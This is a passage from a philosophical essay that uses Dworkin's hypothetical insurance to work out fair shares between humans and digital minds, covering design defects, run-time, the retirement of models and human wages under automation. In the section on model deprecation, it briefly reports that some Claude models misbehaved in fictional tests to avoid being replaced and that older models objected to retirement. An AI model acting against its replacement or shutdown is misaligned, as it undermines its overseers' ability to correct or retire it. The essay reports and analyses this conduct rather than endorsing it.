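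This is a much better result for humans, but they use 40 of their 41 units to stay alive. Buyers' fear of disaster protects humans from destitution but doesn't give them a fair share of anything else. The protection also depends on buyers having that fear, and Roemer and Trannoy think a theory of justice should compensate Bob without having to assume that people are cautious enough.

### Adding solidarity

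Moreno-Ternero and Roemer accept that the veil is impartial but deny that impartiality is enough for justice. They add solidarity, the idea that members of a society should share its good and bad fortune. Under one of their axioms, if a person falls ill and becomes less able to turn wealth into welfare, either nobody's share changes or the sick person gets more and everyone else gets less.

This axiom and the rule that equally able people get equal shares together exclude reverse payouts. Suppose a rule gives a digital mind 111 units and a human one unit. Now replace the human with a second digital mind and keep the total at 112. This change is like an illness in reverse, so under the axiom the newcomer can get at most one unit and the first digital mind must get at least 111. But the two are now equally able, so they must get 56 units each. These requirements contradict each other, so the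 original division is not allowed.

Solidarity does not fix how much more than an equal share humans should get. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer add further conditions, including that disabled people should never receive so much that they end up better off than able people. The remaining rules all equalise some index of wealth and welfare, with equal wealth at one extreme and equal welfare at the other. In the example with one human in ten, each human could get anything from 100 to 917 units. An index that multiplies wealth by welfare would give each human 526, the same as the insurance buyer whose *g* is 2.

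In his half of Williams and Otsuka's article, Williams argues that people who favour priority for the worse off find it hard to say how much redress justice requires. They either risk placing unreasonable burdens on the better off or have to rely on intuition. Insurance has an advantage here, because a buyer at least gives a definite answer for a given *g* and *k*.

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer concede that no one can derive priority without first assuming something very close to it. They also consider whether self-interested people might adopt solidarity as a long-term bargain, with Andrea helping Bob this year and Bob's descendants helping hers later. They doubt it, since people who are not very averse to risk would not find the bargain worthwhile. Digital minds would have even less reason to accept it, because a digital mind that helps humans is unlikely to need the same help. In *The Veil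 of Ignorance Violates Priority* (2008), Moreno-Ternero and Roemer conclude that we should reject the veil as a tool for discovering what justice requires. That seems too strong, because the veil gives sensible answers for fixed costs and favours Bob when buyers are cautious enough. But it cannot guarantee priority for the worse off, so anyone who thinks justice requires that priority needs another argument for it.

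### Priority for groups

Giving priority to worse-off individuals may not protect humans if digital minds use resources efficiently enough. Group prioritarianism therefore gives priority to worse-off groups. It adds up the well-being within each group, applies a function that rises ever more slowly, such as a square root or a logarithm, and then adds the results.

Suppose one human and nine digital minds share 1,000 units, and the human again gets a hundredth of the benefit. The best division gives the human about 10 units and each digital mind 110 under a square-root function, but 500 and about 56 under a logarithmic one. The choice of function matters as much here as *g* does in the insurance market, and it is no easier to justify.

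The split also depends on how we divide minds into groups. If the nine digital minds counted as nine groups because they had different makers, everyone would get 100 units under the logarithm. If they remained one group but grew to 999 members, the single human would still get half of everything. It seems implausible that one person's claim could depend so heavily on how we classify others. Insurance buyers would have no reason to choose such a rule, because each of them will live one life, and a large total for their group doesn't help a member who gets little of it.

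### A small share of a much larger total

Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise instead of a formula. They compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because they expect digital minds to make the world astronomically richer. They recommend the split partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality.

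The compromise depends on that wealth arriving first. Eight billion humans with 100 units each have 800 billion units in total. For that to be only 0.01 per cent of the world's wealth, the total would have to grow 10,000-fold, to 8 quadrillion units. If the split took effect before any growth, each human would have a hundredth of a unit.

It also depends on humans gaining little from more resources once they are comfortable. An insurance buyer who believed this and expected the wealth to arrive might choose something similar. They would first make sure they could live well as a human, then send the rest to the digital minds, because another million units would do more for them if they were born digital. In a poor world, the same buyer would have to decide how much of their living standard as a human to risk for the chance of a better digital life.

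## What cover would pay for design defects and short run-times

Design defects and short run-times are two misfortunes of being digital that a buyer might insure against. Money can often undo both, through repairs or more computing time, so the cost of undoing them matters as much to a buyer as how bad they are.

### What counts as a defect

One test of a defect is Dworkin's rule for cravings, which lets people claim for a craving they wish to be rid of but not for a taste they are glad to have. Suppose a mind that answers customers' complaints feels distress for as long as it runs. It wants the distress to stop, so it has a claim by this test, even though it may do its work perfectly well. In 1989 the philosopher G. A. Cohen used a similar human case against Dworkin. He imagined a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards unless he takes an expensive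 medicine. The man lacks no power, so Cohen thought a theory about resources could not explain why he should get the medicine. Dworkin replied that a condition that makes pain unavoidable without costly treatment is plainly a handicap. Insurance buyers would probably agree, since almost any ambition is easier to pursue without constant pain.

A mind that forgets everything after an hour might not wish for anything different, because it would never find out what it had lost. But a faulty memory is a lack of ability, not a taste, so the mind's claim depends on what buyers would have paid for cover, whether or not the mind complains. Anyone who hoped to finish a long piece of work would have paid something.

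Calling this memory faulty seems to assume a normal length of memory, but digital minds have no species to set that norm. Makers could sell minds that remember for an hour, a year or a century. Insurance doesn't require a norm, because buyers can compare the benefit of a longer memory with its cost. Extending a memory from an hour to a year would transform most lives, but going from one century to two might not be worth the premium.

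The maker might release a new version of the complaints mind that feels the same distress but welcomes it as proof of its dedication. This version would have no claim under the craving test alone. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively advise makers against producing a mind that will probably be unhappy, even if it would be glad to exist. They don't object to all designed motives, and they want AIs that can judge their own creation to be likely to approve of it. But they worry that a maker could design a mind to consent to misery.

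In their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why designing a digital mind's preferences may be less objectionable than designing a child's. Programmers have to give the mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. A digital mind might also be more unified than a human one, with no hidden desires for the designed ones to suppress. That would make the contented sufferer harder to help. When a human claims to welcome suffering, we can suspect that part of them objects, but this mind may have no such part.

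A mind that suffers but approves of its condition can still have a claim in the insurance market, because buyers choose cover before they know which mind they will be. They would insure against distress, and everyone with the same condition would get the same payout, whatever they think of it. This works only if that approval isn't one of the ambitions buyers bring to the market. The market could exclude the approval, as it could an installed taste for risk, if whoever installed it stood to gain from lower payouts.

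As another safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto later changes to the mind after seeing their effects. That could expose an update that taught the complaints mind to welcome its distress. It would not help a mind that had welcomed its distress since it first ran.

### Repair or cash

A software repair can be copied, whereas a cure for a human disease usually has to reach patients one at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the memory fault does 40 units of harm to each mind that has it, and that a repair costs 50,000 units to develop and almost nothing to install. If 100 minds had the fault, paying each 40 units in cash would cost 4,000, far less than the repair. If a million minds had it, cash would cost 40 million, while the repair would cost a twentieth of a unit per mind. Buyers would choose cash if fewer than 1,250 minds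 had the fault and the repair if more did.

Some changes that look like repairs don't help the mind making the claim. If an operator deletes a forgetful mind and runs a better one in its place, the operator has helped a different mind. Retraining has the same problem if it changes so much that the original mind doesn't survive. For smaller changes, the craving test helps. Removing a craving that the mind disowns is a repair, but removing an ambition it endorses so that the fault stops bothering it is not, because the fault is still there.

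If nobody can repair the complaints mind's distress, money may do it very little good. A buyer would then spend little on cover for that mind, and might even choose a reverse payout. The minds that suffer most could therefore receive the least from insurance. This is a good reason to forbid makers to create such minds, as Bostrom and Shulman's proposal implies, instead of deciding afterwards what to pay them.

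### Claims against the designer

Unlike a child's genes, which are usually nobody's fault, a digital mind's architecture is someone's work, so a mind with a defect could claim from its designer or from a common pool that everyone pays into. Dworkin's scheme is a common pool, which could tempt designers to take less care because the pool would cover the defects. He did not face this problem with blindness.

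Suppose a defect costs 40 units to put right, and 30 per cent of untested minds have it. Testing costs the designer 5 units per mind and cuts the rate to 10 per cent. The expected cost is then 12 units for an untested mind and 9 for a tested one (4 for defects and 5 for testing), so a designer who had to pay for defects would test. But if a common pool pays for them, the designer saves 5 units per mind by skipping the tests, and the pool pays out an extra 8. A designer who contributes a thousandth of the pool's income bears less than 0.01 units of that extra cost.

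In a footnote to his lecture on health care, Dworkin left open whether insurers should be able to charge smokers and mountain climbers more, and which behaviour would count as voluntary. A digital mind doesn't choose how carefully its designer tests it, so a higher premium for badly built minds would punish the victims. The designer made that choice and should pay the extra charge.

*Dworkin's prudent insurance ideal*, a paper in medical ethics, offers another revision of Dworkin's scheme, meant to help unjust societies deal fairly with health problems that injustice has caused. Careless design calls for a similar change, because spreading its cost evenly would make careful designers, and the minds they build, pay for other people's negligence.

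If minds could only sue their designers, many would get nothing. A designer may have gone bankrupt, or may have tested properly and been unlucky. A designer could also argue that the mind has not been harmed, because a different design would have produced a different mind in its place. A court would have to answer this argument, known as the non-identity problem, before awarding damages. An insurance pool would avoid the problem by paying for the condition whether or not anyone had made the mind worse off. The best arrangement is probably for the pool to pay the mind promptly, then recover the money from any careless designer.

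### A bond before creation

The pool can recover nothing from a designer with no money, so a society might require designers to put up money in advance. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Unless society limited births, some people would have enormous numbers of children they could not support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. They consider requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or limiting births with a quota of permits. They suggest that if we would accept such rules for humans with this ability, we may also apply them to digital minds.

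The proposed bond is meant to protect the welfare system from large numbers of births, but it could also encourage careful design. If a designer had to deposit 40 units per mind and lost the deposit when the defect appeared, a careless designer would expect to lose 12 units per mind and a careful one 4. The incentive is the same as under liability, and the money is available even if the designer goes bankrupt. A quota would limit the number of defective minds but raise no money for them.

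It is hard to set the size of a bond for defects that nobody has seen before. A large one would also shut out poor creators. If the bond were 40 units per mind, a company could borrow the 40 million it needed to create a million minds, while a digital mind on low wages might never save enough to copy itself once. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that limits like these would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans as they are now. A lower bond for creators with a record of sound designs would soften the effect, though it would favour established companies.

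Bostrom and Shulman hold that both the original developer and whoever causes a particular copy to run should consider its welfare. This suggests that the developer, who decides how well a mind works, could post a bond against defects, and the operator, who decides how long it runs, could post one against early deletion. The size of the operator's bond should depend on how much run-time buyers would have insured.

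### Insuring what money cannot replace

*The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, a 1977 paper by the economists Philip Cook and Daniel Graham, studies insurance for irreplaceable things. An owner who is offered a fair price will insure a bicycle for its full value, because money can buy another. No payout can replace the only photographs of someone's parents. Cook and Graham showed that the usual rule still applies, and the buyer should choose the amount of cover that makes the marginal utility of money equal with and without the loss. Even if the photographs matter a great deal, their owner should not insure them if losing them doesn't change how much an extra dollar would help the owner.

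How much cover someone should buy depends on whether the amount they would pay to get the lost thing back rises with their wealth. If it stays the same, as with the bicycle, they should insure in full. If it rises, they should choose cover that still leaves them worse off than if the loss had not happened.

Suppose a mind's well-being in each year is the square root of what it spends that year. With one year to run and 100 units to spend, its lifetime well-being is 10. It would have the same total with 80 years to run and only 1.25 units to spend, so it would pay up to 98.75 units for 79 more years. With 200 units, it would pay up to 197.5. But if nobody can sell it those years, it has no reason to buy insurance that pays cash for losing them.

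### Buying the missing years

Run-time differs from the photographs because an operator can sell more of it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all minds run for one experienced year and half for 80. Each starts with 100 units, and none can run for more than 80 years. Each extra year has a running cost, *c*, on top of what the mind spends on living well.

Take one short-lived mind and one long-lived mind. If the policy buys *e* extra years, the two have 200 − *ce* units to spend over 81 + *e* years between them. An even split across all those years does the most good, whichever mind the years belong to, and gives a combined well-being of

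√[(81 + e) × (200 − ce)].

A buyer with an even chance of being either mind chooses the number of extra years that maximizes this. Each mind's total in the table includes any running costs. Everyone pays a premium of half the payout, so the payout equals the difference between the two totals.

| Cost of running an extra year | Extra years bought | Spending per year | Short-lived mind's total | Long-lived mind's total | Payout |
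|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 197.5 | −195 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 2 | 40 | 160 | −120 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 1 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 79 | 1.2 | 104 | 96 | 7.9 |

If each extra year costs 3 units, the buyer purchases no extra years and takes nearly everything from the short-lived mind. If each year costs 1 unit, the short-lived mind gains 59.5 years and receives a payout of 40 units. At 0.1 units per year, the buyer gets all 79 missing years for 7.9 units.

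The payout changes sign because extra years change how much the short-lived mind gains from money. If it runs for only one year, it must spend all 100 units in that year, and the last unit adds 0.05 to its well-being. The long-lived mind spends 1.25 units a year, and one more unit adds about 0.45, nine times as much. The buyer therefore sends money to the long-lived mind when extra years are expensive. When they are cheap, the short-lived mind has more time in which to spend money and a running cost to meet, so the buyer sends money to it instead.

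An extra year is worth buying as long as minds spend more per year than they cost to run. In this example, the buyer chooses no extra years if each costs more than about 2.47, and all 79 if each costs less than about 0.84. The payout is zero at a cost of 1.25. At a cost of 2, the buyer still wants the short-lived mind to have 9.5 extra years but also takes 60 of its 100 units. Below 0.84, the payout only has to cover the cost of the missing years, so it shrinks as they get cheaper.

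The reverse payout at a cost of 3 is harsher than it looks, because a short-lived mind that kept its own 100 units could buy about 16 extra years. The buyer behind the veil gives up those years for the chance of a richer long life, and a buyer who turns out to be short-lived gets one year and 2.5 units.

This result assumes that a year with nothing to spend is worth no more than not existing. Suppose instead that being alive for a year is worth 1 unit of well-being, as much as spending 1 unit of resources in that year. At a cost of 3, the buyer would then purchase about 30 extra years, and the payout would be 40 instead of −195. Most people would probably value being alive at least that much, so the negative figures are more a reason for caution about the method than a prediction of what cover would pay.

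The limit of 80 years also protects the short-lived mind, because only that mind can use extra years. If any mind could run for any length of time, a buyer facing a cost of 0.1 would want the two minds to have about 1,040 years between them, but would not care how the years were divided. Giving each mind 520 years would be as good as giving one mind a single year and the other 1,039, because the formula gives a mind's thousandth year the same weight as its second. A buyer who thought dying young was especially bad would have to give early years more weight, and the short-lived mind's claim would then be strong even without a limit.

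### Costly care at the end of life

Dworkin thought that sensible people would refuse some insurance that could lengthen their lives. In his lecture, he called buying cover for life support in a persistent vegetative state a "dominant mistake", meaning a bad choice whatever happens later. He said the same of cover for expensive life-saving treatment in the late stages of dementia.

Dworkin thought that most people looking ahead from youth would not buy cover for most treatment in the last months of life. They would rather spend the premiums on education, training or investment than on four or five more months in poor health. He said that almost 40 per cent of American health spending went to people in their last six months, and he accepted that many of them wanted the extra time. Someone who fell fatally ill the day after buying cover would be glad to have it, but buying it would still have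 been an antecedent mistake, meaning a bad choice given what the buyer knew at the time.

The philosopher Tom Hurka objected in a comment on Crooked Timber that this lets the young decide for the old, who may have very different views about what makes life worth preserving. Chris Bertram, who wrote the post, replied that the decision belongs to an idealised young person who is well informed and vividly aware of how things will look later. Buyers of run-time insurance would need the same awareness, because someone imagining a life of 80 years may not see how much a week matters to a mind that has only a week.

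Another commenter, Neel Krishnaswami, questioned Dworkin's sense of what costs too much. He compared the cost of kidney dialysis, about 200 dollars a day, with that of a basic hotel room in New York, though the same cost sounds extravagant when stated as 70,000 dollars a year. Similarly, a digital mind's running costs may look very different when stated per calendar day than per year of experience.

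Dworkin thought that buyers might well cover life-saving treatment for diseases that strike early, especially if it was likely to work. More computing time for the short-lived mind in the example fits that description closely, because the extra years would come near the beginning of its life and would be as good as its first. His argument therefore does not count against cheap run-time for a healthy mind. It does count against very costly extensions, and against running a mind that has permanently lost the ability to experience anything.

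Hypothetical insurance gives less guidance about a mind that doesn't age than about a human. Failing health gives buyers a reason to stop paying for extra years of human life at some point. A digital mind might be as healthy after 10,000 years as after ten, so buyers would have to set a limit based on cost, or on how much they valued making an already long life longer.

### Storing a mind instead of running it

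An operator that cannot afford to run a mind may still be able to store it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of the most advanced AIs keep enough information to reconstruct them, so that people could later revive them and improve their lives. Ideally, a developer would save the full state of each running copy when it stops. If that costs too much, the developer could keep what it needs to recreate the state exactly, including the trained model, the random numbers used and what users typed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of an AI's running budget on storage may be reasonable.

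Storing a mind and running it later could make each year of run-time cheaper. If the cost of running a mind halved every two years, a year that costs 3 units now would cost 0.1 in about a decade. A buyer might therefore pay for storage and a later restart instead of run-time today. The policy would have to include the restart, because a mind that is never restarted gets no more experience than a deleted one.

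AI companies already make some of these decisions about their models, although nobody has established that today's models have interests. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to keep the weights of every model the company releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and Anthropic could use them to run the model again. The promise also covers future models that the company uses heavily internally.

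Anthropic said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to models, researchers' needs, and the fact that some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced. It also cited the possibility that retirement matters morally to the models themselves, which it called the most speculative reason.

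Since then, Anthropic has mostly stored models and stopped running them. Its *Model deprecations*, a list of retirement dates, shows that it retired eight models in 2026. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, has a version date of 5 August 2025 and was retired exactly a year later. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and gave it a newsletter after it asked for somewhere to publish its reflections. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic said it remained uncertain about the moral status of its models and did not promise to do the same for other models. Keeping every model available would be expensive because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the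 number of models.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI had withdrawn the model once before and brought it back after some subscribers asked for more time and said they liked its warmth. Some business customers kept limited access until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page. In a May 2025 post quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to keep the weights of the older GPT-4 on a special hard drive for future historians.

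Whether keeping weights could benefit a digital mind depends partly on what counts as one. If the whole model is a single mind, saving its weights preserves it. If each conversation is a separate mind, as Beckmann and Butlin think possible, the weights alone preserve none of them, and keeping the model available creates new minds without extending the lives of earlier ones. Reviving an earlier mind would also require the transcript of its conversation. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's policy, argues that the policy sets a good precedent but probably does little for the models directly.

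Interviews with models raise the same difficulty as the complaints mind that welcomed its distress. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models objected strongly to retirement and newer ones much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Anthropic says it deals with models' misbehaviour partly by training them to view retirement more positively. A model's calm is therefore weak evidence that retirement doesn't harm it. Its objections are also weak evidence of harm, because a model trained on human writing could have learned to object to being shut down even if shutdown wouldn't harm it.

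## What cover would pay for being human in an automated economy

A translator who can't find work in an automated economy has lost none of the abilities that Dworkin's handicap insurance was meant to cover. She sees, hears and remembers as well as her grandparents did. If being human entitles her to compensation, the reason is either that human abilities fall short of some standard or that digital minds have made those abilities worth very little.

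### Whether being human is a handicap

We can call someone's powers deficient only by comparison with something else. We could compare the translator with other humans, with what she might have been, or with the ablest minds around her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996) examines all three comparisons. It is about people born with severe cognitive disabilities, but many of its examples are animals, and these apply well to humans living beside digital minds.

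McMahan considers a healthy dog whose well-being is low by human standards. A person reduced to the same level would be very badly off, yet the dog may be flourishing. He concludes that how much well-being a creature has is a separate question from how well its life is going. By contrast, the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart is said to have let his cat keep his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat and not a person.

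The usual explanation is that the dog does well for a dog. By the same standard, a human who thinks a thousand times more slowly than a digital mind has no handicap, because all humans think at about that speed. McMahan rejects this standard. He imagines that some chimpanzees are engineered to think like ten-year-old children and breed until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. The norm for the species would then have risen, and ordinary chimpanzees would count as unfortunate although their lives had not changed, which McMahan finds absurd. If we classed humans as "minds that can reason", they would likewise go from normal to handicapped once digital minds became the majority.

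In *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, Grau replies that McMahan already allows some comparison with others when judging whether a person is deprived, so he should also accept comparison with the person's species as legitimate. That would count against treating the translator as handicapped.

Comparing people with what they might have been gives odder results. McMahan points out that if genetic enhancement could have made any of us far cleverer, then all of us are already unfortunate. Whether the translator is unfortunate would depend on whether a human could have been digital, and it would be strange if help with her rent depended on Kripke's views about origins.

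McMahan prefers to measure people against the highest powers they have had, or were born with the potential to develop. If a stroke left Bertrand Russell with the mental life of a contented dog, he would be very unfortunate, though the dog is not. The translator still has all her powers, so by this test she has suffered no misfortune. But McMahan admits that he can't say where inborn potential ends. If eye transplants were routine, we would readily say that people born blind because of defective eyes had the potential to see. If clinics routinely moved people onto servers, we might come to say that every human had the potential for a digital life, and to see staying human as an untreated condition.

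Judging our fortune by comparison with the most capable minds around seems to imply too much, since we don't think ourselves unfortunate for not being gods. Yet McMahan describes a case where the comparison seems right. You wake one morning to find that everyone else's mental powers have increased overnight. Yours haven't changed, but you are now unfortunate because you can't compete with other people and they may ignore or pity you. You would also compare yourself with them because you have always thought of them as your fellows. If you lived in a remote space colony and heard that this had happened to everyone on Earth, you probably wouldn't feel that anything bad had happened to you.

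The translator is more like the person who wakes up than like the colonist, because she sells her work in the same market as the digital minds. McMahan doesn't think feeling left behind gives anyone a claim of justice, because whom people compare themselves with is fairly arbitrary. But for someone who thinks justice requires equality, it is enough that the translator has less than others to whom justice applies, even if she isn't unfortunate.

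McMahan thinks justice applies to beings with certain psychological capacities, such as rationality and autonomy, which most humans have and dogs lack. He notes that other theories limit justice to those who can contribute to a cooperative enterprise. If nobody will pay for human work, such a theory might exclude the translator when she most needs justice.

### Mice, humans and digital minds

Equality might also require far too much. Most animals have much lower well-being than most humans, and the food industry alone uses more than 60 billion land animals, so equal well-being would seem to require enormous transfers from humans to animals. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who wrote about this in *Of Mice and Men*, called it the "Problematic Conclusion", according to *If you’re an egalitarian, how come you’re a speciesist?*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog. He suggested equalising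 well-being relative to cognitive capacities instead. A mouse with little well-being may have most of the well-being a mouse can have, so equality would then require giving it much less.

Vallentyne's measure suits humans as long as they have the greatest capacities. Suppose a mouse has 9 units of well-being out of a possible 10, and a human has 50 out of 100. The mouse has less well-being, but the human has a smaller share of what they could have, so the measure favours the human. Now add a digital mind with 300 units out of 1,000. It has six times the human's well-being but only 30 per cent of what it could have, so by this measure it is the worst off of the three. Resources would then go from people to digital minds, although the measure was meant to stop them going from people to mice.

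The blog post defends large transfers to animals and raises other objections to Vallentyne's measure. The measure would give less weight to the interests of people with severe cognitive disabilities, which few would accept. Vallentyne could set a threshold above which differences in capacity stop mattering, but the post's author knows of no non-arbitrary way to set one. A threshold at about the level of ordinary human reasoning would protect humans very well, but digital minds could fairly ask why it should be there.

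Insurance buyers can ask what they would give up to avoid the consequences of a condition, without choosing among these standards. Few would pay much to avoid merely being slower than a digital mind, but most would pay something to avoid being unable to afford food, so cover for being human would mainly insure against low earnings.

### Why buyers would not insure for a film star's income

Dworkin's earnings policy pays the difference between a chosen level of income and what the policyholder can earn. Dworkin thinks buyers would refuse the highest level on offer, even though it would give a film star's income to anyone who could not earn one. Brown sets out his reasons in detail, and some invented figures make them easier to see.

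On an island of 100 people, one person could earn 1,000 units a year as a film star and everyone else could earn 20. To bring the other 99 up to 1,000, the insurer has to pay each of them 980, which requires a premium of about 970 per person. After paying it, everyone has about 30, so most people gain about 10 units.

The talented person loses this bet. She owes a premium of 970 whatever work she does, and only full-time acting would cover it, so she cannot work as a mechanic or an administrator, or act part-time. Dworkin called this enslavement, and he thought the risk of it would deter people from buying very high cover.

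Modest cover is a better bargain. If one person in twenty cannot earn a living and the policy pays them 15, the premium is only 0.75. A buyer who never claims can pay that from almost any job and is hardly worse off than an uninsured person. Dworkin thought that prudent people would, on average, insure for a decent standard of living but for less than the average income. Even so, in 1981 he thought there was a compelling case for cover well above the income levels at which people in Britain and the United States then qualified for unemployment benefit.

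He also expected buyers to prefer premiums that took a larger share of their actual earnings as those earnings rose. A film star who became a mechanic would then pay a premium based on a mechanic's earnings.

### Guarding against idleness

Unlike his premiums, Dworkin's payouts depend on what people *could* earn, since otherwise anyone could stop working and claim. The insurer assumes a claimant can earn the covered income until they prove otherwise, perhaps by showing that they looked for work at that income and couldn't get it. Some insurers might require training first. If the claimant proves they can't earn the covered income, the insurer pays the difference between it and a slightly lower one, which it now assumes they can earn. The claimant can then try to disprove that too, and so on for lower incomes. Dworkin thought buyers would accept these rules because they keep premiums low.

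Brown objects that the rules pressure people with modest talents to work. In his example, Jane and John both insure for an income at the thirtieth percentile, which is about what a decent life costs. Jane turns out to be able to earn at the eightieth percentile, so she can take a lower-paid job or work part-time and still live decently. John can earn at most at the thirtieth percentile. If he cuts his hours, he falls below a decent standard of living and still owes a quarter of his earnings in premiums, but he gets no payout because he could have earned more.

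Nobody is forcing John to work, but Brown thinks most people want a real choice of occupation and would pay extra for it. They could buy a policy that paid out whenever their actual earnings fell short, without any test of what they could have earned. It would also spare claimants what the philosopher Jonathan Wolff called "shameful revelation", or having to prove to someone that they lack talent. Brown notes that some life insurers already sell older customers policies that require no medical examination, and that some people pay more for that privacy.

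When Brown put these examples to Dworkin at a London symposium in March 2001, Dworkin replied that if buyers would on average prefer such a policy, equality requires it. He had earlier accepted that a state might base payments on actual earnings to protect privacy or save administrative costs, but only as a second-best. His answer to Brown is consistent with his theory, in which the buyers set the terms. It also means that the strict rules were only his guess about what buyers would choose, and buyers who might turn out to be human could well choose differently.

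### A floor under human earnings

Imagine an economy in which every human can earn 5 units a year and every digital mind can earn 100, and buyers want to guarantee everyone at least 30. One buyer in ten will be human. Humans pay the premium too, so the payout, *b*, has to cover the premium as well as the 25 units that a human is short:

5 + b − 0.1b = 30.

The payout is about 27.8 and the premium about 2.8, which leaves each digital mind with 97.2. If *p* is the chance of being human, the payout is 25/(1 − *p*) and the premium is *p* times the payout. The table applies these formulas to 8 billion humans and various numbers of digital minds.

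| Digital minds | Chance of being human | Payout | Premium | Left for each digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.9 | 250 | 225 | Nobody could pay |
| 4 billion | 0.67 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 billion | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 72 billion | 0.1 | 27.8 | 2.8 | 97.2 |

When nine buyers in ten are human, the premium is more than twice what a digital mind earns. Average income is only 14.5, so no scheme can give everyone 30, even if it charges digital minds more and humans less. A floor of 30 would require at least about 2.9 billion digital minds, and at that number each could keep no more than 30 of its 100 units. Shiller's median forecast for 2045 was 874 million digital minds.

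So while digital minds are few, they can't insure humanity against a collapse in wages. Fewer than a billion digital workers could not replace eight billion people unless they were very fast, but wages could still collapse if systems that are not minds did most of the work. Software doesn't need interests of its own to translate a contract. The income would go to whoever owned those systems, and the pool would have to collect its premiums from them. On Dworkin's island, the auction would have given everyone a fair chance to own a share. Real ownership is far less equal, so other humans would owe much of what the translator was due in those years.

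The pool might also borrow against the premiums of digital minds that do not exist yet. Median forecasts from the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed imply that the cost of covering humans would fall rapidly between five and ten years after the first digital mind, so a loan might need to last only a few years. If digital minds arrived more slowly than forecast, humans would be left with the debt.

Dworkin's reasons for modest cover are much weaker once humans are rare. With one human in ten, giving everyone the average income of 90.5 would take a premium of 9.5, which a digital mind could pay even if it gave up most of its work. Brown reports Markovits's calculation that insuring even for the average income carries a risk of enslavement. In this example, that is plainly true when nine buyers in ten are human, because the premium is then 85.5 and a digital mind would have to work at nearly full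 capacity to pay it. Buyers who expected humans to be rare might insure for much more than a decent minimum, unless they thought resources did humans too little good.

The insurer would also have less reason to worry about idleness. If one buyer in ten is human and every human stops working, the premium for a floor of 30 rises from 2.8 to 3.3. Checking up on eight billion people could easily cost more than the half-unit per buyer it would save. With two humans for every digital mind, the same idleness would raise the premium from 50 to 60, so some checks might be worth their cost. Brown's policy without tests therefore gets relatively cheaper as humans become rarer. A test would also be less shameful for humans, since almost none of them could earn 30.

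Strict rules would be hardest on the few people who could still earn a good income. Suppose a human violinist can earn 33 by performing full-time, or about 30 after the premium. She gets no payout even if she stops performing, so if she tires of touring she has no income. Her neighbour, who could earn only 5, can stay at home and receive about 25 after the premium. The violinist is in John's position, and most buyers who imagined being her would probably pay a little more to avoid it.

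### What automation does to wages

The example assumes that automation leaves humans with low earnings and digital minds with high ones. Economic models suggest that either assumption could be wrong.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered insurance against innovation in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). A new technology can raise total output and still lower the wages of people whose work it replaces. In an ideal economy, people could insure against this before they knew whether they would gain or lose. The winners would then compensate the losers, and innovation could leave everyone better off. Nobody can buy such insurance, so redistribution has to take its place. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that under plausible conditions a government could fund the compensation with taxes that do not discourage production.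 Their insurance is close to Dworkin's market, but they ask whether everyone can gain from innovation, while Dworkin asks what the lucky owe the unlucky.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) considers what happens to wages when computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo distinguishes work that growth depends on ("bottleneck" work) from work that it doesn't ("supplementary" work). Computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work, while humans may keep some supplementary work. A person's wage then approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of total income approaches zero.

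A share close to zero does not have to mean starvation wages. If the computing power that could replace the translator would otherwise produce 5 units a year, she will earn about 5. Eight billion people on that wage would earn 40 billion units in total, which is half of an 80 billion unit economy but 0.5% of an 8 trillion unit economy. Whether they can live on it depends on the price of food and housing. In the model, a large economy could probably afford to top up their wages, but most of the money would come from the owners of computing power.

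Human and digital workers would both do worse if cheap copying drove wages down to the cost of running a digital mind, as Shulman and Bostrom warn it could. Digital minds that earned 1 unit a year and needed all of it for hardware could not pay a premium. The gains would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land and energy. Digital minds also could not pay if their operator kept everything they earned, even if their work was worth 100 units a year. In either case, they would be as poor as the humans their premiums were supposed to help.

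### An equal income too small to live on

A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work, is a common proposal for dealing with unemployment caused by AI. Shulman and Bostrom argue that it may not be sustainable once digital minds have an equal claim to it. As the number of digital minds grows, an equal payment from a limited budget has to fall, first below what a human needs to live and then towards what a digital mind needs.

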